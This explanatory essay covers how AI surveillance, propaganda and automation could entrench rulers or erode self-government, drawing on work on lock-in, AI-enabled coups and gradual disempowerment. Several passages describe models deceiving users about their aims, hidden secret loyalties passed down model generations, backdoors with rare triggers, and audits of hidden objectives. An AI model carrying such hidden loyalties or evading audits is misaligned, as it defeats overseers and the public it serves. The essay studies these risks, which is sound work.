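# AI Surveillance, Information Warfare and the Loss of Privacy as Routes to Catastrophe

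## What the scenario claims and the terms it uses

Governments, companies and political movements have long watched people and tried to influence what they believe. Artificial intelligence makes both cheaper. The claim is that it could make them so cheap and thorough that one ruler, state or company becomes practically impossible to remove, or that a population loses the ability to govern itself. On this view, either outcome could affect so many people for so long that it would count as a catastrophe.

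*AI-enabled surveillance* is the use of AI to collect, link and interpret data about people at a scale that human watchers could not reach. An *information operation* is an organised, usually covert, attempt to change what a population believes or says, for example through a network of fake accounts posing as local voters. *Information warfare* is the sustained use of such operations.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a strong version of the claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a government that uses powerful AI to break into computer systems, make sense of all the communications it finds there, and draw up a complete list of people who disagree with it, including people who have never said so. It could then crush disloyal groups while they were still forming. Meanwhile, personal AI agents would steer opinion, drawing on years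 of interaction with each citizen. Amodei has in mind systems much more capable than those of early 2026, and his warning about where they could lead is not based on measurements.

### Two ways of losing control over rulers

In one outcome, a president, party or company uses surveillance and propaganda to make its own removal much less likely. This is called *entrenchment*. Mild cases are common, such as a mayor redrawing voting districts in his own favour. *Lock-in* is the extreme form, in which some feature of the world, such as who rules, is very likely to persist for a very long time. The English keyboard layout is a small, harmless example, since almost everyone keeps it because almost everyone else does. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, puts the span at centuries, millennia or longer, though its author admits that the definition is a bit vague.

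*Stable totalitarianism* is the worst political form of lock-in, in which a regime subordinates the whole population to the state and lasts for centuries or longer. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, divides the path to it into three steps. A totalitarian regime must emerge, dominate a large part of the world, and then entrench itself against foreign rivals, resistance at home and the changes that come with time and succession. 80,000 Hours considers the whole path possible but not particularly likely.

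Some versions of the argument need two further ideas. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, here means AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A *dominant institution* is an organisation that has uncontested military and economic superiority and seeks to keep it. A dominant institution with AGI might outlive its founder, because the AGI could keep running it to the founder's specifications.

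The other outcome is the loss of *collective self-government*, which can happen without anyone winning. Collective self-government is a population's ability to form views, organise, and replace or correct those who rule it. Tenants who want to dismiss a bad building manager similarly need to find out what he did, talk to one another and vote. If forged notices cover the board and no one can tell which messages come from real neighbours, the manager stays by default.

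Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how a whole society could drift into that position. In their scenario, news organisations cut costs by publishing generated text. Platforms filter for, and so reward, material that looks trustworthy. Readers stop checking because it takes more effort than it seems worth. Each decision makes business sense on its own, and there is no single culprit whom voters could remove. Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the same careers organisation, uses the term "epistemic interference" for the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate in their own interests. She includes both deliberate manipulation and side effects that happen to favour the powerful. She calls this the least well-studied of the routes she considers, and thinks it probably would not produce extreme concentration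 of power by itself.

*Concentration of power* is the gathering of political, military or economic control in so few hands that others can no longer check it. It connects the two outcomes because a confused public is less able to stop a power grab, and those who seize power can then keep the public confused. One mechanism Hadshar lists is a *secret loyalty*, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users or the law. She compares it to a human spy. It also resembles an accounting program that a founder has rigged to hide his withdrawals from his partners.

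The outcomes still require different evidence. Entrenchment requires an actor with a motive and the means to act on it, while the slow loss of self-government requires only incentives that push many people the same way. People may never be able to point to a moment when something was taken from them. Amodei raises a similar possibility for deliberate takeovers, which might need only surveillance and propaganda and involve no clear event to respond to.

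### What AI adds to cameras and wiretaps

Before the current generation of AI, recording people was already cheap, but understanding the recordings was expensive. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) illustrates the difference with a private detective. A detective hired to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy plants a bug and reports what the person said. Phones, payment cards and email services automated surveillance years ago, but spying still needed someone to listen. Governments could search messages for banned words, but that method is coarse and easy to get around.

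Listening to everyone's phone calls takes an enormous amount of labour. If the residents of an imaginary city made ten million minutes of calls a day, a security service would need about 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a break to hear every call once. They would then have to combine what they had heard. Generative AI can condense an hour-long meeting to a page and sort millions of conversations by topic, and, as Schneier points out, its operators can copy it by the million. Computing power and access to the data then become the limits on mass listening.

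Easier interpretation also means that an agency no longer has to pick a suspect first, as it did with a wiretap. It can search stored conversations for everyone who discussed a certain subject last month, or everyone who is planning to attend a protest. Schneier adds that an analyst could uncover an organisation's structure by looking for a person who gives similar instructions to several others, then tracing how those instructions are passed down.

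Linking data to people matters as much as collecting it. *Deanonymisation* is the linking of data or an account without a name to the person behind it. Someone who complains about her employer under a false name may also have mentioned her town, her dog's breed and the bus she takes. Each detail fits thousands of people, but the combination may fit only her. A patient investigator could always have worked this out for a single account, but doing it for every account is a new possibility.

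Some legal protections have depended on the old shortage of labour. Amodei, for example, thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record all conversations in public places, but until recently the recordings would have been close to useless because they were so hard to sort. With AI, officials could transcribe them and combine them into a picture of the loyalties of many or most citizens, without any change in the law.

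The scenario does not require the machines to be right every time. Schneier concedes that they miss important things and make mistakes, as people do. A system that wrongly flags one per cent of ten million loyal citizens gives the police 100,000 false leads. That would overwhelm an agency that had to prove each case in court, but it might matter much less to a regime that is content to frighten innocent people.

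### The causal chain

The scenario has six steps that lead from data to lasting harm. Agencies and companies collect data about people. AI makes it possible to interpret the data with little effort. The authorities find opponents early, ideally before the opponents have found one another. Propaganda shapes public opinion, or a flood of false and contradictory material confuses people. Challenges to those in power then fail, whether they come through elections, courts, strikes, protests or officials who refuse orders. Finally, such challenges keep failing over time.

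The third link is complicated because people change their behaviour when they think someone is watching. A *chilling effect* is the lawful speech, reading or association that they give up for that reason, as when an employee decides against looking up a trade union on an office computer. This can help a ruler by leaving him fewer meetings to police, but it can also hide what people think. *Preference falsification* is the public expression of views that differ from one's private views, usually out of fear, as when someone praises the boss's plan in a meeting and mocks it on the way home. When a whole country does this, the ruler faces the *dictator's information problem*, the difficulty a feared ruler has in learning what subjects and officials really think and do. Amodei assumes that powerful AI could solve the problem by inferring disagreement that people never make explicit. But if people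 learn to watch their words in private as well, the data may get worse even as the software improves. Much of the disagreement about AI and autocracy is about which of these effects is larger.

The fifth link could also fail if people refuse to carry out an autocrat's orders. Autocrats have so far needed people to do this, and Amodei observes that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Software that only identifies dissidents doesn't remove this check, because someone must still arrest them.

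| Link | What could break it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies and companies collect data | Legal limits, encryption, refusal to share | Field data on systems in use; cases of restraint |
| AI makes the data cheap to interpret | Errors, poor data, anonymity that holds | Experiments on identifying people |
| Authorities find opponents early | Self-censorship, false alarms | History of secret police; formal models of information; field data; experiments on watched behaviour |
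| Propaganda shapes or confuses opinion | Audiences that ignore or distrust the messages | Persuasion experiments; recorded information operations |
| Challenges fail | Officials who defect, protests that grow too fast, independent courts | Formal models of protest; history; field data; cases of restraint |
| The failure persists | Succession, foreign rivals, economic decline | Arguments about AGI; history; forecasts and expert surveys |

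Nobody can test the last link by experiment, so it rests on argument, analogy and judgement. The earlier links are easier to study, but good evidence for one does not carry over to the next. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that each step in AI catastrophes generally needs its own argument. If each of the six links had a four in five chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have only about a one in four chance. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out alternative routes. For example, a society can lose the ability to correct its rulers through confusion alone, without anyone hunting for dissidents.

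### When repression becomes catastrophe

The volume containing Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) describes a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, and it lists totalitarianism alongside nuclear war and biological weapons. This definition gives a rough scale but doesn't say how long the damage must last. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about ten per cent of the world's population across a wide area but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. They count authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people through AI surveillance as catastrophic, along with the failure of democratic institutions under sustained disinformation. They count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential.

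For this claim, an outcome is catastrophic if it meets three conditions: it takes political choice away from a population of roughly that size, which could be the population of a single very large country; it outlasts the people who brought it about; and the usual means of correction no longer offer a realistic way back within a generation or two. These thresholds are matters of judgement. A catastrophic outcome is also existential if recovery is impossible even in the longer run.

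Most repression falls well short of this. A government that taps the opposition's phones and wins an election has committed a serious abuse, but voters may still remove it at the next one. Even mass murder can fall outside the definition, which concerns whether a society can escape its regime rather than how much people suffer under it. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population, according to 80,000 Hours, but ruled for only four years. The economist Bryan Caplan, previewing his chapter on Econlib (2005), thought the best thing one could say about the main totalitarian regimes was that they had not lasted very long.

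Concentration of power does not meet the definition by itself either. Hadshar notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so even a successful seizure of a powerful government could leave a long path to control over the future. Severity is no substitute for an account of permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by a given date does not show that it never will, and that people who delegate decisions to AI have lost their agency permanently only when realistic means of restoring it are gone. They express the point as a sum:

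P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

C is a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe, E is a permanent existential outcome, and Q is the probability of avoiding E once C has happened. For example, if C had a 10 per cent chance and Q were 90 per cent, the first term would be 1 per cent. These numbers are invented; Sienicki and Sienicki give none. An analyst who looks only for coups and crackdowns will leave out the last term, which covers permanent losses that occur without C, including a gradual surrender of authority to automated systems.

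Any pathway therefore has to explain why correction fails, and Hadshar offers three reasons. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did all the work and all the fighting. A government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after his death. A single world power would have no foreign enemies. These reasons assume general automation, AI government and world domination, respectively, each of which requires far more than good surveillance. Someone who expects cameras, language models and propaganda to prevent correction without them needs another explanation of why no rival faction, foreign power or mass protest would succeed over several generations.

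## The argument that AI could make a regime permanent

Two works give the fullest account of why correction might keep failing. In a 2008 chapter, Caplan asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended and what might have kept them going. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove the main causes that have brought down governments. Surveillance plays a smaller part in that argument than one might expect.

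### Succession and richer neighbours

The totalitarian governments Caplan has in mind, including those of Russia, Germany and China in the last century, killed more than 100 million civilians. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to keep power, and used the rest to try to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers, remaking human nature. Hardly anyone changes that much by choice, so the regime has to threaten terrible punishments and carry them out often enough for people to believe the threats.

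This makes the regime depend on the convictions of whoever runs it. A new leader who no longer shares those convictions can end the terror and stay in power. Something like this happened in two of the three best-known cases. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, although the Communist Party held on until 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. The third regime, Nazi Germany, fell to foreign armies. In his preview on Econlib, Caplan asks whether the short life of these regimes was "inherent or accidental". He thinks totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk if it was inherent, but is one of the most important if it was accidental and future rulers can learn from their predecessors' failures.

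His explanation is that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each leader hands over to another believer, and that the existence of freer countries makes this less likely. Potential successors need to know about foreign science, weapons and trade, because a state that shuts these out falls behind its rivals. While they are learning, they also see that people abroad are richer and happier. A promising young official might spend two years at an embassy in a country where the shops are full, come home, keep his doubts to himself for thirty years, and then take over. Finnveden and colleagues give an older example of outside influence. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

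Technology could break this pattern by solving the problem of succession. A drug that greatly lengthened leaders' lives would postpone it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* discusses better lie detectors, which could keep everyone except true believers out of important jobs. In an extract from his chapter, reproduced in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan suggests that a regime could test people's genes and bar those with a tendency towards critical thinking from the party. A more ambitious regime, he adds, could breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages, until a secret sceptic had almost no chance of reaching the top. His evidence is that political orientation has a significant genetic component, but this is far from showing that a test could pick out one future reformer among millions of party members. Surveillance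 and lie detection therefore look like more practical ways to screen out sceptics.

World government could also break the pattern. With no free countries left, officials would have nothing to compare their own system with and no rival to keep up with. Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could persuade people to unite the world's governments for protection, and suggests on Econlib (2008) that unification may be the greater threat. He gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more, but said that anyone the chapter made afraid for their future was taking him too seriously. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, because countries need to coordinate against other catastrophes.

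It is unclear how much longer rulers would stay in power if they lived longer. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably something else, such as a coup, would remove most of them soon afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that longer lives alone would make dictatorships permanent. It weakens Caplan's argument less, because Stalin and Mao were far from average dictators. Both died in office, and their regimes softened because of their successors' beliefs.

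### What *AGI and Lock-in* assumes

Finnveden and colleagues assume that roughly human-level AGI exists and that someone has solved the *alignment problem*, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. When they discuss enemies, they also assume that a dominant institution is already in place. In their main scenario, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up this institution and give it the means to defend itself.

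From this they conclude that the institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say explicitly that their claim is mostly about whether this is feasible, not how likely it is.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in differently from the philosopher Toby Ord. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that this definition requires saying for whom change is impossible. Suppose a ruler leaves his country to AI officials that could rewrite its constitution but never would. They would count this as lock-in if a very well-informed observer would have seen many possible futures before the event, but only a few with any real chance afterwards. They admit as a drawback that this test also covers a thoughtful society that has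 considered its values for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

### Storing a founder's goals

A founder who wants his rules to outlast him has always had to write them down and hope that strangers read them correctly, but writing leaves out most of what he thought. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, but nobody can ask them about moral dilemmas that come from new technology. An AGI could preserve far more of a founder's thinking. It could spend years discussing awkward cases with him, until it could predict his answer to almost any question. If engineers learn to copy a human brain in software, which researchers call *whole-brain emulation*, a regime could even store the founder's own mind and consult it. Either method would work equally well for a ban on terrible weapons, a rule that decisions must be democratic,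 or lasting obedience to one family.

Hardware fails, though, and over a million years small faults would add up. Digital error correction deals with this. In the simplest version, a computer keeps several copies of each piece of data, compares them regularly, and repairs any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at each check, independently of the others. Real hardware is much more reliable than that. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about three times in 10,000. With five, it would be wrong about once in 100,000. Each extra pair of copies cuts the risk by a factor of about 30.

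Calculations need protection too, because a mistake early in a long computation can spoil everything that follows. Running each operation on several machines and passing on the most common answer can correct such mistakes. Keeping the overall error rate constant in a computation of *w* operations requires a number of machines per operation proportional to log(*w*), so the total work is proportional to *w* log(*w*). A computation of a trillion operations is a million times longer than one of a million operations, but it needs only twice as many machines per operation.

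All of this requires errors to be independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also keep copies on different continents and replace any it lost. Then only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could wipe out the founder's instructions. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI civilisation could survive most natural catastrophes, because large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing plants, which computers running on nuclear power don't need.

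### Keeping AI officials loyal

Stored goals have no effect unless someone acts on them. Human officials have their own ambitions and consciences, so a dominant institution would give AGI every task necessary for its survival, including the work of soldiers and administrators. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to align such systems, but they argue that lock-in needs only a relatively simple solution. The institution would need only human-level systems, so it would not have to control a superintelligence. It could also ban unaligned competitors, which would let it use alignment methods too slow and expensive for a company in a race. The AI would not have to share a ruler's values exactly. A ruler might prefer an AI that mostly shared his values to a long line of imperfect heirs, because the AI would never need a successor.

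An AI system that is loyal to a regime at first may not remain so. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but a system can also change by correctly processing new information. For example, an AI official instructed to protect "the nation" may understand the word quite differently from the founder after two centuries of migration and moving borders. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if the same is true of AGI, learning about the world could gradually alter its goals.

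The remedy is to give less power to systems that have been learning for a long time and more to systems that have hardly changed. The institution could regularly reset an AI official to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. Constant resets would make jobs that require experience, such as designing a new power station, impossible. For those jobs, a less experienced copy of the AI engineer could check the work and approve each new design. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them argue. If their answers depended on the order, something would have gone wrong. A majority vote would remove drift that affects only a few copies at random.

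The copies could also test one another by putting another copy through a simulated crisis without telling it whether the crisis was real, questioning thousands of its duplicates in different situations, or trying to read its internal computations directly. Finnveden and colleagues use made-up numbers to estimate the cost of the last of these. If a human-level model took 50 days to understand 50,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), the cost of analysing all its own parameters would be within a couple of orders of magnitude of the cost of training it. That could be a hundred times the training cost, but a dominant institution might be willing to pay it.

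Testers cannot set every test that might expose a disloyal AI system. Such a system could behave well until it saw the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. It could recognise them by multiplying them together, but the testers couldn't find them and so couldn't trigger the bad behaviour in advance. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it meets an unprecedented input like this, and inspecting its internals for any plan to turn disloyal.

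There might also be an argument so persuasive that it turned every copy against the founder. A vote among the copies would be useless, because they would all change their minds together. The institution could train a weak AI to recognise the argument and keep it from reaching the other AIs. If doubts remained, the institution could stop all philosophical inquiry and, in the extreme case, all technological and social change. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because it would be compatible with complete stagnation.

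### Holding off challengers

With loyal AI doing all the essential work, people could no longer harm the institution by striking or refusing orders, so they would have to attack it. The institution would begin with military superiority, and it could build enough loyal systems to far outnumber both people and disloyal machines. A new invention would be unlikely to let a weak opponent overcome that lead. Finnveden and colleagues think alien civilisations are the main exception, but by the best models they know of, contact with one is probably billions of years away.

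They think their arguments about preserving information and suppressing challengers are solid, but they are less sure about aligning AI and preventing drift. They know of no specific credible objection to total stability, but they admit that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

### What one watcher per person would cost

The most thorough way to suppress challengers, short of replacing the whole population, would be to assign one AGI to watch each person constantly. Finnveden and colleagues think this is much more than stability requires, but they use it to show that even an extreme programme could be affordable. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 AI chips cost about $10 an hour. Together, they can perform between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, which is probably at least as many as a human brain. If an AGI needs no more computing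 power than a brain, each watcher would cost about $10 an hour at that price.

The rest is arithmetic. A year has 8,760 hours, so one watcher would cost $87,600 a year. Watching 8.2 billion people would cost about $718 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world economy produces. Finnveden and colleagues say that computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. Applying those two rates to the 2022 price gives the following costs:

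| Price of computing | One watcher, per year | 8.2 billion watchers, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 price | $87,600 | $718 trillion |
| One decade later, 6 times cheaper | $14,600 | $120 trillion |
| One decade later, 300 times cheaper | $292 | $2.4 trillion |
| Two decades later, 36 times cheaper | $2,433 | $20 trillion |
| Two decades later, 90,000 times cheaper | $0.97 | $8 billion |

These figures extrapolate from the historical range and are not a forecast. The range is too wide to support firm conclusions. After one decade at the slow rate, universal watching would still cost about as much as the world produces in a year, while at the fast rate it would cost about 2 per cent of that. The totals leave out cameras, microphones and networks. They also assume that the chips exist, but in 2022 there were only enough for a few million watchers, or fewer than one for every thousand people.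 Finnveden and colleagues note that current hardware is approaching physical limits, but they expect AGI to speed up progress and make the world much richer. On that view, even constant surveillance of every individual would take only a small fraction of the economy's capacity.

Reading what people write is far cheaper than watching everything they do. Suppose a person sends and receives 20,000 words a day in messages, emails and posts. That is about 27,000 *tokens*, the fragments of words that language models process. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read all of it for about $10 a year. The annual cost would be about $1 billion for a country of 100 million and about $80 billion for the world's 8.2 billion people. Model prices vary a great deal, but even at ten times the assumed price the world total would be about $810 billion, or 0.11 per cent of the $718 trillion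 above. A medium-sized state could still afford to read what its own population writes.

A surveillance system that monitors only text would not capture spoken conversations at home, and its analysis would be weaker than that of a human-level system. But a government could buy one without having AGI or dominating anyone.

### How little a dominant institution might need to watch

Finnveden and colleagues suspect that a dominant institution could manage with far fewer than one watcher per person, though they call this part of their argument more speculative. It would have to stop others from acquiring weapons or forces that could threaten it. It might also have to prevent unauthorised space travel, because people who escaped could build a rival civilisation beyond its reach. An army large enough to challenge it would be hard to hide even without much surveillance. A weapon capable of worldwide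 destruction might be easier to hide, but any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to look for such weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for more surveillance starts from that need.

Controlling ideas would probably matter even less. Autocrats today censor books and websites because they depend on people who might read them. If soldiers, police and officials were all loyal machines, citizens could publish whatever they liked about the government without threatening it. Finnveden and colleagues allow for two exceptions. The AI systems might be vulnerable to certain arguments, and the institution would then have to keep those arguments from spreading. The institution might also rely on an inferior but more stable kind of AI, and would then need to stop anyone from developing a better one.

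Mass surveillance therefore matters more on the way to dominance than after it. A ruler who still depends on people has to worry about what his generals say at dinner and whether the dockers are planning a strike. Once he no longer needs them, their opinions can't hurt him much. The finished regime would watch its AI officials most closely, reading their thoughts and testing their loyalty again and again. So close surveillance of citizens may be a sign of how much a country's rulers still depend on them.

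This also means that a locked-in regime need not look like the totalitarian states Caplan describes. It could leave people rich and free to talk but unable to change anything important. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it could even let the population change policy by voting, if its founders had wanted that. Whether such a regime would be a catastrophe depends on which choices it ruled out.

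### Objections to permanence

Finnveden and colleagues assume aligned AI, but they cite several arguments that alignment could be very difficult. If it fails, human rulers could not rely on AI officials and so could not use them to make a regime permanent. They reply that if people keep building more capable systems without learning to control them, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world. People could avoid both outcomes by agreeing not to build such systems, an option the paper mentions only briefly.

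Drift is harder to answer, because a regime could be permanent only if its risk of collapse were extremely small. An institution with a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk would have to stay below about 0.7 in a million. No experiment on AI systems could establish a figure that low before someone relied on it. However, a regime that closed off political choice for three generations would be a catastrophe in the sense used here even if it later collapsed, and an annual risk of around 1 per cent would give it a reasonable chance of lasting that long.

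In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated minds, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that a typical emulated mind might experience a thousand years in one calendar year. In a passage that Finnveden and colleagues quote, he reasons that even a short period for humans would therefore leave time for a great deal of politics among the emulated minds, and he doubts that anyone could promise stability over tens of thousands of their years. Finnveden and colleagues instead suggest that human leaders facing that much upheaval might have to make society far more stable just to survive their own natural lifespans, and that extending this stability further might then take little extra effort.

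Cybersecurity is Finnveden and colleagues' main doubt about how little control would be enough to make a regime permanent. They wonder whether some hack could cause worldwide problems in a highly centralised world that it wouldn't cause in a more divided one. The doubt is serious because copying protects against independent failures, such as an earthquake destroying one data centre, but a flaw in software shared by ten thousand data centres could open all of them to the same attacker. Running several different designs would reduce this danger but make it harder to keep their goals identical. Finnveden and colleagues see a similar trade-off in how the institution interprets its goals. A single central interpreter would prevent conflict between the institution's parts but would be a single point of failure, so they suggest having several interpreters that settle their differences before anyone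 acts.

It is also uncertain whether anyone would want to build such an institution. Some rulers have tried to control the distant future. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and put up monuments meant to last for ever, but after his death the old religion gradually returned and many of the monuments were torn down. A modern ruler with better tools might still hesitate to create something he couldn't change if he later regretted it. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would do it, but add that people could approach lock-in gradually, seeking first a few decades of stability and later a few centuries. And if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, a civilisation that lasts long enough should expect to enter one. If that chance were 0.1 per cent a year, a figure invented for illustration, the probability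 would reach about 63 per cent after a thousand years. The reasoning fails if the annual chance shrinks over time, for instance because people learn to recognise the danger and guard against it.

Rivals are the most serious obstacle, because the argument assumes there are none. A state that shares the world with other powers can't reset its best AI engineers every week, ban superior AI or stop scientific progress without falling behind. Caplan's dilemma about young officials therefore applies to machines too, since the experience that keeps a regime competitive may also change its goals. Technology may also help opponents at home. 80,000 Hours notes that mobile phones make it easier to organise against a totalitarian regime, and quotes Ord as saying that the internet and encrypted messages have given rebels new tools, although Ord sees a credible chance that the balance will shift towards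 control. Finnveden and colleagues answer that AI might help rival powers cooperate, since they could jointly build systems to enforce a compromise that none of them trusts the others to keep. They could then reach dominance by treaty. A single ruler who wanted dominance for himself would first have to defeat or outgrow everyone else, while still depending on human soldiers and officials who could refuse to help him.

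## Arguments about seized power and weakened self-government

Rulers depend on workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could do the work of all these people, which would let a small group or even one person seize a state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same dependence but argues that people could lose control of their governments without anyone trying to take it.

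### Why rulers have needed their subjects

Kulveit and colleagues think people may influence a government more through its dependence on them than through open means such as voting, lawsuits and protest. A state needs taxpayers to fund it, soldiers to defend it and officials to run it, so it has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably willing. The researchers suggest that this dependence helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies, because both had to invest in schools and the rule of law.

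*Rentier states*, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil, show what can happen when this need weakens. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less reason to bargain with taxpayers. AI could put other governments in the same position. Suppose workers pay 80 per cent of a country's taxes and half of them refuse to pay. The government loses 40 per cent of its tax revenue and probably has to negotiate. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and workers pay only 10 per cent, the same refusal costs the government 5 per cent.

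The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one, so established institutions can survive a windfall. Being needed by rulers has also not always protected people, since slave owners depended completely on slaves. People gain leverage only if they can withhold their help together. Oil states also still need human police officers and clerks, whereas AI might remove the need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once, and there is no existing example of a country where that has happened.

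### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They acknowledge that the systems of 2025 fell far short of this. To estimate the possible scale, they start with the computing power that the largest AI company might have in 2030, about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If AI used its operations as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI expert. Each could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while an average American works about 1,800, so together they would do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. This range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but even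 the lowest figure would give one company's managers the equivalent of a quarter of the world's roughly 20 million full-time researchers.

*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems openly obey one leader above everyone else. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want this, and a head of state who commands the armed forces can argue that their robots should obey him. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a military under pressure from a foreign rival trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. A human officer ordered to surround parliament could call a colleague or a lawyer, but a robot might have only the information its commander gave it, and he could use another AI to search for a legal argument that would get it to comply. Robots could be built to refuse to join a coup, but to do so reliably they would sometimes have to disobey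 a general who insisted that his order was lawful, and armies may not trust a machine with that judgement.

Secret loyalties would be harder to spot. In the scenario that most worries Davidson and colleagues, the head of a leading AI company has replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models do the same to their successors, and some later models eventually control weapons. By the time a defence ministry tests the weapons it wants to buy, the loyalty may be several generations old. A secret loyalty would be far harder to build than a *backdoor*, which makes a system misbehave on a few rare inputs, because the system would have to serve its master flexibly in situations he had never foreseen.

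Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their aims, though in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to discover. They cite a test in which teams of auditors looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The teams that could examine the model's training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. Finding a secret loyalty may therefore depend as much on what a company lets inspectors see as on their skill.

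A group might also gain power by having much better AI than anyone else, even if no army had bought robots. The cost of training the most advanced models has been rising about 2.5 times a year, which squeezes out smaller developers, but the computing power needed to match a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year. Four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless forecast that power will concentrate once AI can do AI research by itself. They estimate a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after that point, better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years did. The gap between the leader and a rival four months behind would then be about as large as the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Company heads could also keep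 the best model from their own staff, who would no longer need it for their work.

A plotter could seize power without controlling the whole army. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small forces can succeed if other units don't intervene. But coups are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be. Replacing soldiers with machines could remove that obstacle if the machines' command structure favoured one person, if they were secretly designed to serve someone, or if someone hacked them. A plotter might also build a robot army in secret. None of these methods requires persuading the public or knowing what it thinks.

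### How an elected leader might do it

In a *self-coup*, a leader who gained office legally uses its powers to remove the checks on him. Davidson and colleagues sketch one that relies heavily on surveillance and persuasion. A head of state cites national security to bring all advanced AI development under a new agency, and keeps the best system for himself. He uses it first to help his party win landslides with finely targeted messages, then to watch the population and take selected opponents to court. He secretly orders a cyberattack on essential services, blames a foreign state and claims emergency powers. Finally, he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own.

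| Step | Use of surveillance | Use of persuasion | What could work instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes control of AI development | Little | Helps him justify the new agency | Existing legal powers; allies in the legislature |
| Wins large majorities | Helps him target messages | Essential to this version | A weak opposition; unfair voting rules |
| Prosecutes opponents selectively | Finds their offences | Little | Loyal prosecutors with ordinary records |
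| Declares an emergency | Little | Makes people accept his explanation | A genuine crisis |
| Dissolves the legislature | Finds people who plan to resist | Convinces them that they will lose | Military AI that obeys him |

Surveillance contributes most to the prosecutions, because governments often lack the staff to make full use of their legal powers. A tax office might be able to audit only 5,000 of a country's million business owners each year. With AI, it could examine them all and find small errors in 300,000 returns. The president's officials could then prosecute only the 400 of those owners who gave money to the opposition. Every charge would be accurate, so a judge hearing one case at a time would see nothing wrong. The abuse would be visible only when the people prosecuted were compared with the owners who also made errors but were not charged. This kind of surveillance requires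 only tax returns and donation records.

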